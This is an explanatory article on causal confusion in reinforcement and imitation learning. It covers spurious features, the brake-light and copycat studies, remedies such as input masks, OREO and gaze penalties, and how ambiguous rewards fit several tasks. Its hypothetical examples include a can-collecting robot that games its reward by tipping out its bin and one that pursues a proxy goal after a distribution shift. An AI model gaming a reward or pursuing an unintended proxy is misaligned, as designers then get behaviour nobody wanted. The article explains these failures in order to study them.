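# Causal confusion in reinforcement learning and how ambiguous rewards produce it

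## What causal confusion is and the terms needed to follow it

Causal confusion occurs when a machine learning system bases its decisions on something that accompanied success in training but did not cause it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns the rule that a blue sky makes it safe to accelerate. The rule worked in training because the weather was mostly clear. The car fails under Seattle's clouds, even though road curvature, speed and steering affect safe driving there exactly as they did in California.

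The car is a thought experiment, but real systems have failed in the same way. Some of them were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical scores for its actions, and the scores are one suspected cause of the failures. If several tasks would earn the same scores in every training situation, the scores do not favour the task the designers intended over the others.

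### Agents, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the *agent*, and everything outside its direct control is the *environment*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which in this simple version is only its battery level, high or low. It then takes an *action*. It can search for a can, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to the charger. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. The robot gets +1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

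The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. For the can robot, a policy can fit on one line, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". For an agent that plays a video game from pixels, the policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, which training changes to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the state of the world from the *observation*, the information about it that reaches the agent. Observations often contain far more than the task requires, as when a camera that shows the road also shows the sky.

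Many tasks divide into *episodes*: one game, say, or one trip through a maze, after which the environment resets and the next attempt begins. The agent's aim is to make its total reward as large as possible on average. Write s for the state and a for the action at each step, from step 0 to the last step T, and R for the *reward function*, the rule that scores the steps. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

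E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where E stands for an expected value, an average over everything that chance may decide: how the environment responds, for instance, or which action the policy picks if it picks partly at random.

In practice, this average covers the *training distribution*, the situations the agent meets in training, each weighted by how often it occurs. A situation that occurs once in ten thousand episodes has little effect on the average, and one that never occurs has none. Designers determine part of this distribution by choosing the levels, roads or rooms where the agent practises. The agent's behaviour determines the rest, because a policy that never enters a room collects no rewards there.

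The designers have an *intended task*, which is what they want the agent to do in training and afterwards. The textbook chapter describes the reward as "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". The reward conveys rather little, since the agent gets one number per step, and only for the steps it takes.

### The barometer

The mercury in a barometer falls shortly before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example, from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, to show how a regularity can mislead.

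Two events *correlate* when the probability of both together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose that in a hundred days the pressure drops on 20, and the barometer's needle falls on exactly those 20. Storms follow on 15 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. The chance of a storm on any given day is 19%, but it is 75% on a day when the needle has fallen, so the barometer is useful for predicting storms.

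The needle does not cause storms. The air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate though neither causes the other. One sign of this is that among days with the same pressure, the needle's reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this "screening off".

A more direct way to find out is to force the needle down and wait. Such an act is an *intervention*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. The usual notation is do(X). In the example,

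P(storm | needle low) = 75%, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm) = 19%.

The first probability applies to days when somebody sees a low needle, and the second to days when somebody moves the needle to low. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with the gauge on an espresso machine. Breaking the gauge and setting it to zero doesn't change the pressure in the boiler.

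However, the experimenter must move the needle independently of the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure first and then sets the needle to match. The needle would still predict storms, so it would look like a cause. Using a coin flip or another randomizing device to set the needle removes this problem.

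Reinforcement learning agents can make such mistakes even though they act and observe the consequences, because they can experiment only with their own actions. The car in California can try braking and accelerating any number of times, but it can never change the colour of the sky while holding the road fixed. An agent's own habits can also create correlations. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a feedback loop, known as policy confounding, in which the policy influences both past and future observations and so correlates features that would otherwise have little to do with each other.

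### Why the fault stays hidden

A *spurious feature* is something observable that correlates with success in training but doesn't cause it. An agent is causally confused when its policy relies on a spurious feature as if it were a cause. For the car, the spurious feature is the blue sky. Clear weather has the same role as the air pressure, because it both turns the sky blue and keeps the road dry. We can test for causal confusion with another intervention, by changing only the color of the sky in the camera image and checking whether the car changes speed.

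Relying on a spurious feature does no harm by itself. Kaddour and colleagues even call such reliance "a feature, not a bug". Ignoring a dependable correlation wastes useful information, unless the model's designers have given it a reason to ignore it. The harm comes with a *distribution shift*, a change between the situations in training and those that come later. The correlation may then no longer hold, but the policy keeps using it.

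A good test score is weak evidence against causal confusion. Developers usually test a trained system on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source, so any correlation that held in training also holds in the test. According to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), distinguishing the true causes of a decision from its correlates is usually very hard, but ignoring the problem does no harm as long as training and testing conditions are identical.

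*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a language model agent trained with reinforcement learning to answer factual questions using a web search and mathematical ones using a Python interpreter. During training, the factual questions came with an irrelevant cue, an empty pair of answer tags. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool, though the question needed code.

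To measure this kind of reliance, the paper groups examples by their combination of correct answer and spurious cue, then subtracts the average error from the error in the worst group. The average alone can hide the problem. Suppose the cue and the task clash in 2% of questions, and an agent gets all of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Its average error is about 4%, while its error in the worst group is 100%. If the data contain no clashes, the average error falls to 2%, and the group where the agent always fails is empty, so its error can't be measured.

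### Incompetence, goal misgeneralization and reward misspecification

An agent can do badly in a new place for quite different reasons. Suppose the can robot now has a camera and practises in a building where every can is red and nothing else is. Its owners then move it to a building with blue cans and red staplers.

The robot may be unable to get around in its new setting. The doorways are narrower, so it gets stuck in the first one and collects nothing until somebody pulls it out. This is incompetence, meaning that the robot's abilities don't carry over to the new setting.

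The robot may instead drive smoothly from desk to desk, steer around the chairs, recharge on time, and fill its bin with staplers. It has kept all its abilities but now uses them for something nobody wanted. "Collect red things" is a *proxy task*, a task other than the intended one that earned about the same reward in training. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy task after a distribution shift, though researchers have also defined it formally. In many settings it is more worrying than a failure of ability, since a robot stuck in a doorway does little further damage.

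*Reward misspecification* means that the reward function scores the wrong behaviour highly, so an agent that maximizes reward will behave wrongly, even in the building where it trained. Suppose the reward function gives +1 whenever a can drops into the bin, wherever the can came from. The robot may then learn to tip out its bin and pick up the same cans again, all day. The textbook chapter has a similar case in chess, where an agent that earns rewards for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if that loses the game.

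The stapler robot's reward function contained no such mistake. It paid +1 for a can and nothing for a stapler, and it would have paid the same in the new building. But the old building had no red staplers and no blue cans, so "collect cans" and "collect red things" earned identical rewards in every episode. An *underspecified* reward is one that gives two or more different tasks the same score in all training situations. The words "in all training situations" carry much of the definition. Whether a reward is underspecified depends on the reward function and on the training distribution together, and one can cure the fault without touching the function. A single red stapler on a desk in the old building would have been a *separating situation*, one in which the intended task and the proxy earn different rewards. (Whether one stapler among thousands of cans would have changed what the robot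 learned is a harder matter.)

Causal confusion is also harder to detect during training than a misspecified reward. Designers who watch training closely have a fair chance of catching a misspecified reward, because they can see the bad behaviour alongside the high score. Watching the stapler robot in the old building would not have revealed the problem, because it was collecting cans there.

Both faults can also occur with a single reward function. If the designers had saved money by counting red objects instead of cans, their reward function would have been harmless in the old building but wrong in the new one. Further training in the new building would then have reinforced the agent's pursuit of staplers, whereas the correct reward function would have penalized it, or at least not rewarded it.

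Causal confusion overlaps with goal misgeneralization, but the first term describes what an agent's policy relies on and the second describes what the agent goes on to do. The stapler robot shows both, with colour as the spurious feature. The car under the Seattle clouds might show only causal confusion if it just slows down and speeds up at odd moments without pursuing any particular goal, which would look like incompetence to a bystander.

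### From imitation to ambiguous rewards

The term "causal confusion" dates from 2019, when de Haan and colleagues used it in the title of a study of imitation learning, in which a system copies a human expert without using rewards. In the text they mostly wrote "causal misidentification", and the two terms have been synonyms since. Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea from about 2021, and *GABRIL* (2025), a paper on imitation learning, treats it as an established problem in both fields. An imitator can be wrong about what caused the expert's action, whereas an agent that learns from rewards can be wrong about what earned them. Later writers linked the mistake about rewards to ambiguity in how designers specify a task, arguing that the same reward can stand for several tasks.

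How much of the causal confusion in reinforcement learning comes from rewards that don't distinguish the intended task from its proxies, and which remedies get an agent to learn the intended task?

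## The brake light: how causal confusion was found in imitation learning

*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. A network learns from recordings of an expert to predict the action the expert took given each observation. The designers check the network's *validation* error, which is its error on recordings they kept out of training, and then let it act on its own.

De Haan and colleagues open with two imaginary networks that learn to drive by imitating a human driver. Network A receives an image of the windshield and dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

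A's image contains everything in B's, so A did worse despite having more information. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale sign of causal confusion.

### Seeing the light and setting it

Suppose a recording has 100 time steps, in which the driver stops for two pedestrians and brakes for 20 steps each time. The light at any step shows whether the driver was braking a step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" then predicts 96 of the 100 actions correctly. It fails only at the two steps where the driver starts to brake and the two where the driver lets go. As with the barometer, seeing and setting give different answers:

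P(brake | light on) = 95%, but P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake) = 40%.

If the light were controlled by a coin flip, the driver would still brake for pedestrians. But a network that follows the light does far worse on the road than the 96% figure suggests. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the network never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, in which X is the current observation, made up of several variables, A is the expert's action, and Z is the previous observation and action together. Arrows run from Z to the variables in X because, for example, braking turns on the light, and a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there. Arrows also run from some of the variables in X to A, but the learner doesn't know which. There is an arrow to A from the pedestrian but not from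 the light. The light still correlates with A, because Z is a confounder that influences the light directly and the action through the pedestrian.

Once the imitator takes over, its own actions replace the expert's in Z, and the light no longer coincides with the right action. De Haan and colleagues model any such change in the observations as an intervention on X. A robust policy therefore has to get p(A | do(X)) right, which describes what the expert would do if someone set the observation by force. Cloning fits only p(A | X), which describes what the expert did when the observation arose on its own. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model that gets p(A | do(X)) right for every X must have the correct causal arrows into A.

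### Five tasks with the previous action in view

To test whether trained networks make this mistake, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in five standard tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari games, where the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The comparison version replaced the previous action with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper, and left the number off the Atari screens. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network designs.

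Clones trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Clones given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do so or failed completely. Validation error was close to zero in both versions, so it did not reveal the problem. In Pong, the clones given the previous action had lower validation error but also scored lower.

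The researchers had added the clue to these tasks themselves, so they also reproduced a result from a more natural setting. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) had trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with and some without a record of the car's own recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
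| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the recorded actions. It can't fall below 1, so the table's figures are presumably its logarithm. The network with the history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and crashed about twice as often, although the collision counts vary widely. A car's recent positions reveal what its driver was just doing, so a plausible explanation is that the network learned to copy those actions. The driving scores can't confirm this because they don't show which inputs the network relied on.

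### Searching over input masks

One remedy for a network that relies on the wrong inputs is to find the right ones, but statistics on the recordings are not enough for this. A standard method of inferring causes from passive data keeps a variable as a possible cause only if it still carries information about the action once Z is known. In MountainCar, the present follows almost exactly from the past, so X adds little information to Z. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the spurious previous action shared 0.654. Given Z, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the method would have rejected all three as causes.

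De Haan and colleagues therefore let the imitator act. Before that, they train a single network to represent many policies at once. A *mask* is a list of ones and zeros, one for each input variable, and the zeros blank out their variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ masks, which makes 8 for MountainCar's three variables and about a billion for the 30 that describe a Pong screen. For each training example, the program draws a mask G at random and gives the network both the masked input and the mask:

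predicted action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The network still learns to match the expert, but it has to do so with whatever inputs remain. After training, each choice of G yields a policy that uses only the inputs G lets through. For the car, one of these policies can see the pedestrian but not the light.

The program then searches for the best mask, in one of two ways that the paper offers. In *policy execution*, the program picks a mask, runs its policy for an episode and records the *return*, which is the total reward of the episode. It fits a linear regression of the returns on the masks, which gives each variable a weight for how much keeping it tends to raise the return. It then draws the next mask at random, but favours variables with high weights. The regression makes the search feasible because the program estimates 30 weights instead of a billion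 scores. However, it assumes that each variable affects the return independently, which may be false when one input is useless without another.

The alternative, *expert queries*, requires no rewards. The program runs a mixture of the policies, picks the states where they disagree most, and queries the expert on what to do there. It then gives more weight to the masks whose policies agree with the expert's answers.

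On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes, and the masks it selected kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. GAIL, which trains an imitator by trial and error until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. It learned about equally well with and without access to the previous action, so it doesn't seem to have been confused. In the games, the mask search performed as well as clones that weren't shown the spurious number in Pong and UpNDown, and it improved on the confused clones in Enduro. GAIL never did better than chance in these games.

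Expert queries also helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard interactive method. DAgger runs the imitator, asks the expert for the right action in the states the imitator reaches, and retrains on the answers. It needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper for similar rewards. But the expert-query search was ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

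The method also needs *disentangled* inputs, in which each variable stands for one thing. Pixels aren't disentangled, so for the games the researchers first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. This compression alone lowered performance somewhat. When they deliberately mixed MountainCar's three variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after policy execution and from −140 to −165 after expert queries. They tested the method only on tasks where they had added the spurious feature themselves.

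### Is it causal at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) objected in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem had little to do with causality. They argued that a confounder misleads only if it is hidden, and that in these experiments the learner can observe everything that matters. In that case p(A | do(X)) equals p(A | X), so by the usual definition there is no confounding.

In the 100-step recording, for example, the driver braked at two steps when a pedestrian was in the road and the light was off, and didn't brake at two others when the road was clear and the light was on. These four steps are only 4% of the recording, but a learner that takes both inputs into account can work out from them that braking depends on the pedestrian, not the light.

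Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to limited data or a network that can't represent the expert's policy. The learner then still makes some errors, mostly in rare moments such as the start of braking. Once it drives, its errors affect its next inputs, and it drifts into situations the expert rarely showed. They call this *feedback-driven covariate shift*, where covariate shift means a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. With an error rate of ε per step over T steps, cloning can lead to up to T²ε mistakes in the worst case, while DAgger can keep the total near Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1.

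Spencer and colleagues are right about the definition, and de Haan and colleagues invited the criticism by calling an observed variable a confounder. But a policy that brakes for the light still relies on a spurious feature, even if a perfect learner with unlimited data wouldn't. Forcing the light on and off would expose that reliance, and covariate shift explains why it does so much damage. The two papers hardly differ on how it arises. Spencer and colleagues also write that learners come to rely on features that strongly predict the expert's decisions but shift once the learner is in control.

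If the objection is right, cloning should do well given enough data and a capable network. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven common benchmarks and mostly came close, scoring 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 on Hopper and −107.8 against −99.6 on MountainCar. But these are the standard tasks, where de Haan and colleagues had also seen clones approach the expert, and the dispute is about the versions with the previous action added. On those, Spencer and colleagues report only in general terms that cloning did reasonably well when they repeated experiments with weak cloning results, including de Haan's, using stronger optimization and other networks.

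The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. If the expert occasionally visits every state the learner will reach, designers can run the learner in a simulator, see which states it reaches, and give more weight to the recorded steps that resemble them. Spencer and colleagues prove that the loss then grows only in proportion to T, without querying the expert again. They didn't show an improvement on the benchmarks because plain cloning had left so little room for one. If the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches, reweighting can't help, because the recordings contain no steps from those states.

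They also concede that with a truly hidden common cause, cloning would fail even on infinite data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light. That reading fits if the camera misses the hazard, as it may with a child the driver glimpsed behind a parked van, but not if the hazard is a pedestrian in plain view. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), Swamy and colleagues proved in 2022 that when the expert has such private information, policies that use history and learn while acting can eventually recover the expert's behaviour, while methods that learn only from recordings learn to rely on the confounded features.

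### Copycats

The expert's last action can leak into the input through successive video frames as well as through a dashboard light, because the difference between two frames reveals what the driver was doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. If 0 means brake and 1 means throttle, the expert's actions are 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts all but one of them correctly, but on the road it would wait at the light forever.

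They call this the *copycat problem* and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous action. They also point out that all of de Haan's experiments were of this kind.

They cloned experts on six simulated robots, using two frames of joint positions as input, and then trained another network to predict each policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. If the clones were copying their own past actions, they should be more predictable than the experts, and they were on all six robots. On Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.00107 for the clone and 0.00860 for the expert. This test doesn't depend on a drop in score, which could have many causes. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn, and some clones trained to make a robot run never started moving.

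The remedy targets the previous action, which is already known to cause the confusion. The policy network condenses its observations into an internal summary, and an adversary network is trained to predict the previous action from that summary. The policy network is trained to make this prediction fail while still predicting the expert's action. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the correct next action, because the two are usually the same. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action as an input. Removing information that the next action already reveals then no longer hinders the adversary, so the policy network removes only what the next action doesn't reveal about the previous one. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

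The average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert earned 1,780, and from 592 to 1,296 on a two-legged walker, where the expert earned 2,428. On a simulated humanoid, it rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert earned 4,963. De Haan's mask search, which was allowed 100 interactions, scored 145 on Hopper and 474 on the walker, both below plain cloning. It couldn't run on two of the robots because they had too many inputs. Wen and colleagues blame its dependence on disentangled variables.

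With the adversary alone, the Hopper policy had about ten times the ordinary clone's error on held-out demonstrations, but the policy earned more than twice the reward. A designer who chose between the two by validation error would have picked the worse one. Wen and colleagues had not yet seen significant improvement on tasks with image inputs, and they called causal confusion in those tasks an open question.

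### Hiding objects and following the eyes

In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found a spurious feature in images that nobody had added for the experiment. The Pong screen shows the score, which players don't need to hit the ball. A clone trained on normal screens averaged 3.1 points with the score visible and −15.6 with it covered. A clone trained on covered screens averaged 16.6 with the score covered and 15.9 with it visible. Covering the score is an intervention that doesn't change the ball or the paddles, so the first clone must have relied on the score. Part of its drop might have come from the covered screen being unfamiliar, but the second clone also did better on normal screens, which only the first had trained on.

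Their remedy, OREO, hides objects at random during training so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. A separate network first learns to assign each image patch one of 512 codes. Similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, OREO drops each code with probability one half, along with every patch that has that code. OREO needs no expert queries or trial runs, but it doesn't identify which objects are causes.

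The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player, OREO averaged 105.6% and plain cloning 73.2%. The medians were closer, at 51.2% and 44.1%, so a few games account for much of the gain. De Haan's masks without the search reached 71.7%, and adding the search improved the results only slightly. In a driving simulator, OREO raised the success rate on routes with moving obstacles from 18% to 30%.

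OREO treats all objects alike, even though human players look at some more than others. *GABRIL* uses recordings of the expert's gaze and penalizes the network when the regions that most activate it differ from those the player looked at. This assumes that experts look at what matters and not at spurious features, which *GABRIL* acknowledges isn't always true. On 15 Atari games with the previous action on screen, the gaze penalty improved on plain cloning by 27.1% on average, compared with 11.3% for OREO. The penalty requires eye-tracking only during training, and in two games it worked reasonably well with gaze data for just 20% of the recordings. Because gaze shows only where in the image to look, *GABRIL* does not address the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of frames.

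### Robots and drones in 2026

Both backgrounds and histories mislead real robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull was associated with a white background. The robot often pulled horizontally when the background was white, making the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. A method that traces failures to the demonstrations responsible for them identified the horizontal pulls in front of white backgrounds. Rebalancing the data accordingly raised success to 84%.

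Observation histories have proved harder to handle. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same one twice. Policies that saw only the current images succeeded 14.4% of the time on average. Adding past images lowered this to 12.8%. When the task was to put marshmallows in a bowl, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with nothing in its gripper.

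Mark and colleagues blame poor *coverage*. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and the demonstrations contain very few of them. In one simulated task, the robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers trained the network to output that number as well. Its counts became more accurate on the expert's recordings, but much less so on its own attempts, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had evidently learned to count in a way that worked only on histories like the expert's.

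Their own remedy shortens the history. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks out a few key moments, such as the press of a button, and the policy receives only those and the present. Many different histories then look alike, and average success rose to 53.6%. But on a task with coffee mugs, the policy with the full history caught up once it had enough demonstrations, much as Spencer and colleagues would predict.

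A large number of recordings doesn't guarantee coverage, however. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of an expert flying through simulated forests. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 of its missions. When Lee replaced the previous command in the policy's input with one from a different frame, the output changed by 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the camera image or the destination changed it by only 0.01. The policy was repeating its previous command and made almost no use of the camera image. In the expert's flights, each command is almost always within 0.02 metres per second of the one before, so even millions of frames include few where copying would produce a large error.

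When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. DAgger raised success to 21.1%, but a second round did worse, and the policies still copied the last command on the expert's frames. Lee trained each version only once, so the differences between rounds may be partly due to chance. A safety layer that overrides dangerous commands raised success to 52.2%, but it doesn't stop the copying.

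*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in a small network that learns to correct a large robot model. Whenever a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large model proposed. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the small network raised this to 95% when it couldn't see the proposed action, but lowered it to 40% when it could. Guo and colleagues prove that with this input, the small network faces the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, however much data it has. The term "causal confusion" fits this case somewhat loosely, because the proposed action is part of what the network has to predict.

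They call such failures, including those of robots that ignore their instructions, "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They write that each case has needed its own fix, unless researchers take the laborious option of asking the expert again, as in DAgger. Lee's drone suggests that even asking the expert again does not always work.

### What a return adds

Several of these remedies depend on a hint from outside the demonstrations. Wen and colleagues knew which variable to suppress, *GABRIL* used records of where the player looked, and Mark and colleagues specified what counts as a key moment. De Haan's policy execution needs no such hint, because it runs each policy and scores the result. The policy that follows the brake light agrees with the expert in 96 steps out of 100, but when it drives, it hits the first pedestrian. If the reward penalizes collisions,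 a single score at the end of the episode is enough to identify it as a bad policy.

Copying fails in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. Returns are measured in those situations, while demonstrations come from situations the expert's actions led to. Returns also measure success at the task instead of resemblance to the expert, which may be why using them worked on the Atari games and querying the expert didn't.

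But the search can distinguish two masks only if their policies earn different returns. Suppose that in the simulator every pedestrian is on a zebra crossing and every crossing has a pedestrian on it. A policy that brakes for the stripes then earns the same return as one that brakes for people, so the search can't distinguish them however many episodes it runs.

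## Why one reward can fit several tasks

In the zebra-crossing example, braking for people and braking for stripes earn the same reward. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam (2023), explains such cases by treating rewards as a language in which designers describe the task they have in mind. The description compresses the task. If it compresses too much, the same reward fits several tasks, and the policy may learn the wrong one.

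### A reward as a message

In the thesis, a *requester* wants a task done and an *actor* does it. The requester can only give the actor an expression of the task, Z, which might be a sentence, a demonstration, a set of preferences or a reward. The actor's policy is then π(a | s, Z), the probability of taking action a in state s given Z.

Some of the compression comes from the language. A language without negation, for instance, can't express the absence of something. The rest comes from the speaker, who may choose to say "go to the block" without explaining how to lift each foot. According to the thesis, rewards are likely to lose more information than ordinary language in both ways, because a reward is a single number and many tasks are hard to put into numbers.

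The thesis groups the remedies for causal confusion into three families. Designers can use interventions to find the true causes, as de Haan and colleagues did by running policies with different input masks. They can make the training data more varied, so that spurious features no longer coincide with success. Or they can specify the task more fully. The thesis takes this third approach, using natural language, because interventions become harder as more systems learn from fixed recordings, and more varied data may not break the correlation that matters, especially if nobody knows which one that is.

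### Two bits in a corridor

In a hypothetical corridor of ten squares, an agent starts on square 1, at the left, and a coin always lies on square 10, by the right-hand wall. The designers want the agent to reach the coin, so the reward function gives it a reward of 1 when it does. The agent would have received the same reward at the same moment under at least three other tasks.

| Task | Pays 1 when the agent | If the coin is on square 10 | If the coin is on square 5 |
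|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | touches the coin | pays on square 10 | pays on square 5 |
| Reach the end | enters the last square | pays on square 10 | pays on square 10 |
| Reach the wall | touches the right-hand wall | pays on square 10 | pays on square 10 |
| Keep right | has taken nine steps to the right | pays on square 10 | pays on square 10 |

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. If the four tasks are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, which means two yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right one. Another million episodes in the same corridor would leave the entropy at 2 bits, since all four tasks give the same rewards there.

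Now the designers add one level with the coin on square 5, and the episode continues after the agent touches it. An agent that walks the whole corridor receives 1 on square 5 and nothing on square 10. Only "reach the coin" fits these rewards, so the uncertainty drops to zero. If the designers had wanted the agent to reach the end, the same level would have ruled out only "reach the coin" and left three tasks, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

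This calculation describes what an ideal observer could infer from the rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adjusts the policy when a different action would have earned more reward. An agent that always walks right will pass over square 5 and pick up the coin, so it already earns full reward in the new level and has nothing to correct. To change its behaviour, the designers need a level where walking right earns less reward, such as one where the agent starts on square 5 and the coin is on square 1.

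The figure of 2 bits also depends on the four tasks being equally likely. A network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that also fit the data, may make one task much more likely than the rest. If training produces "keep right" 90% of the time and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the other three tasks, the entropy falls to 0.63 bits, but the chance of learning the intended task also falls, from 25% to about 3%.

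The list of four is incomplete, because any feature that stays fixed during training can give rise to more tasks. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. Few designers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, so the assistant may have learned to book restaurants when the intended task was to arrange meetings wherever she prefers.

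### What the entropy argument gets wrong

The thesis uses entropy differently, treating the intended task N and its expression L as random variables. It argues that compression typically makes the entropy of the expression, H(L), no greater than that of the task, H(N). By this argument, rewards should have lower entropy than sentences and so be more ambiguous.

The inequality must hold if each task has only one expression, because the expression then can't vary more than the task does. But in the thesis, a task can have several. Suppose the designers always want the coin, so H(N) = 0. If they say "get the coin" half the time and "fetch the coin" the other half, H(L) is 1 bit and the inequality fails.

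A more serious problem is that H(L) doesn't measure ambiguity. Ambiguity is how uncertain the actor remains about the task once it knows the expression, which is the *conditional entropy* H(N | L). Suppose the designers pick one of four tasks at random, and then pick one of four sentences at random without regard to the task. The actor learns nothing about the task from the sentence, so H(N | L) is 2 bits, even though H(N) and H(L) are also 2 bits each and comparing them would show no loss.

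The argument does work in a special case. If each task has exactly one expression, then

H(N | L) = H(N) − H(L)

and a lower entropy of expressions does mean more ambiguity. Take the record of rewards from a walk along the corridor as the expression. With the coin fixed on square 10, all four tasks produce the same record, so H(L) = 0 and all 2 bits of uncertainty remain. With the extra level, "reach the coin" produces one record and the other three tasks produce another. H(L) is then 0.81 bits, which leaves an average of 1.19.

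Each reward is a single number, but a reward function assigns a number to every step in every possible situation, so it can specify a task as precisely as a sentence can. For example, a function that gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin distinguishes the coin from the wall as clearly as the words "touch the coin" do. However, the agent receives only the rewards for the steps it takes, not the function itself.

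An instruction can be ambiguous in the same way as a reward. If an agent hears "get the coin" only in corridors where the coin lies by the wall, its training connects the word "coin" with the wall as much as with the coin. Words can resolve the ambiguity only if the agent has learned their meaning elsewhere, as a network trained on large amounts of text may have. Experiments with instructed robots and language models can test whether this works in practice.

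### Which ambiguities do harm

Researchers had already studied this kind of ambiguity in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a program watches an agent act and infers the reward function the agent is maximizing. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), the paper that formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 acknowledged that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

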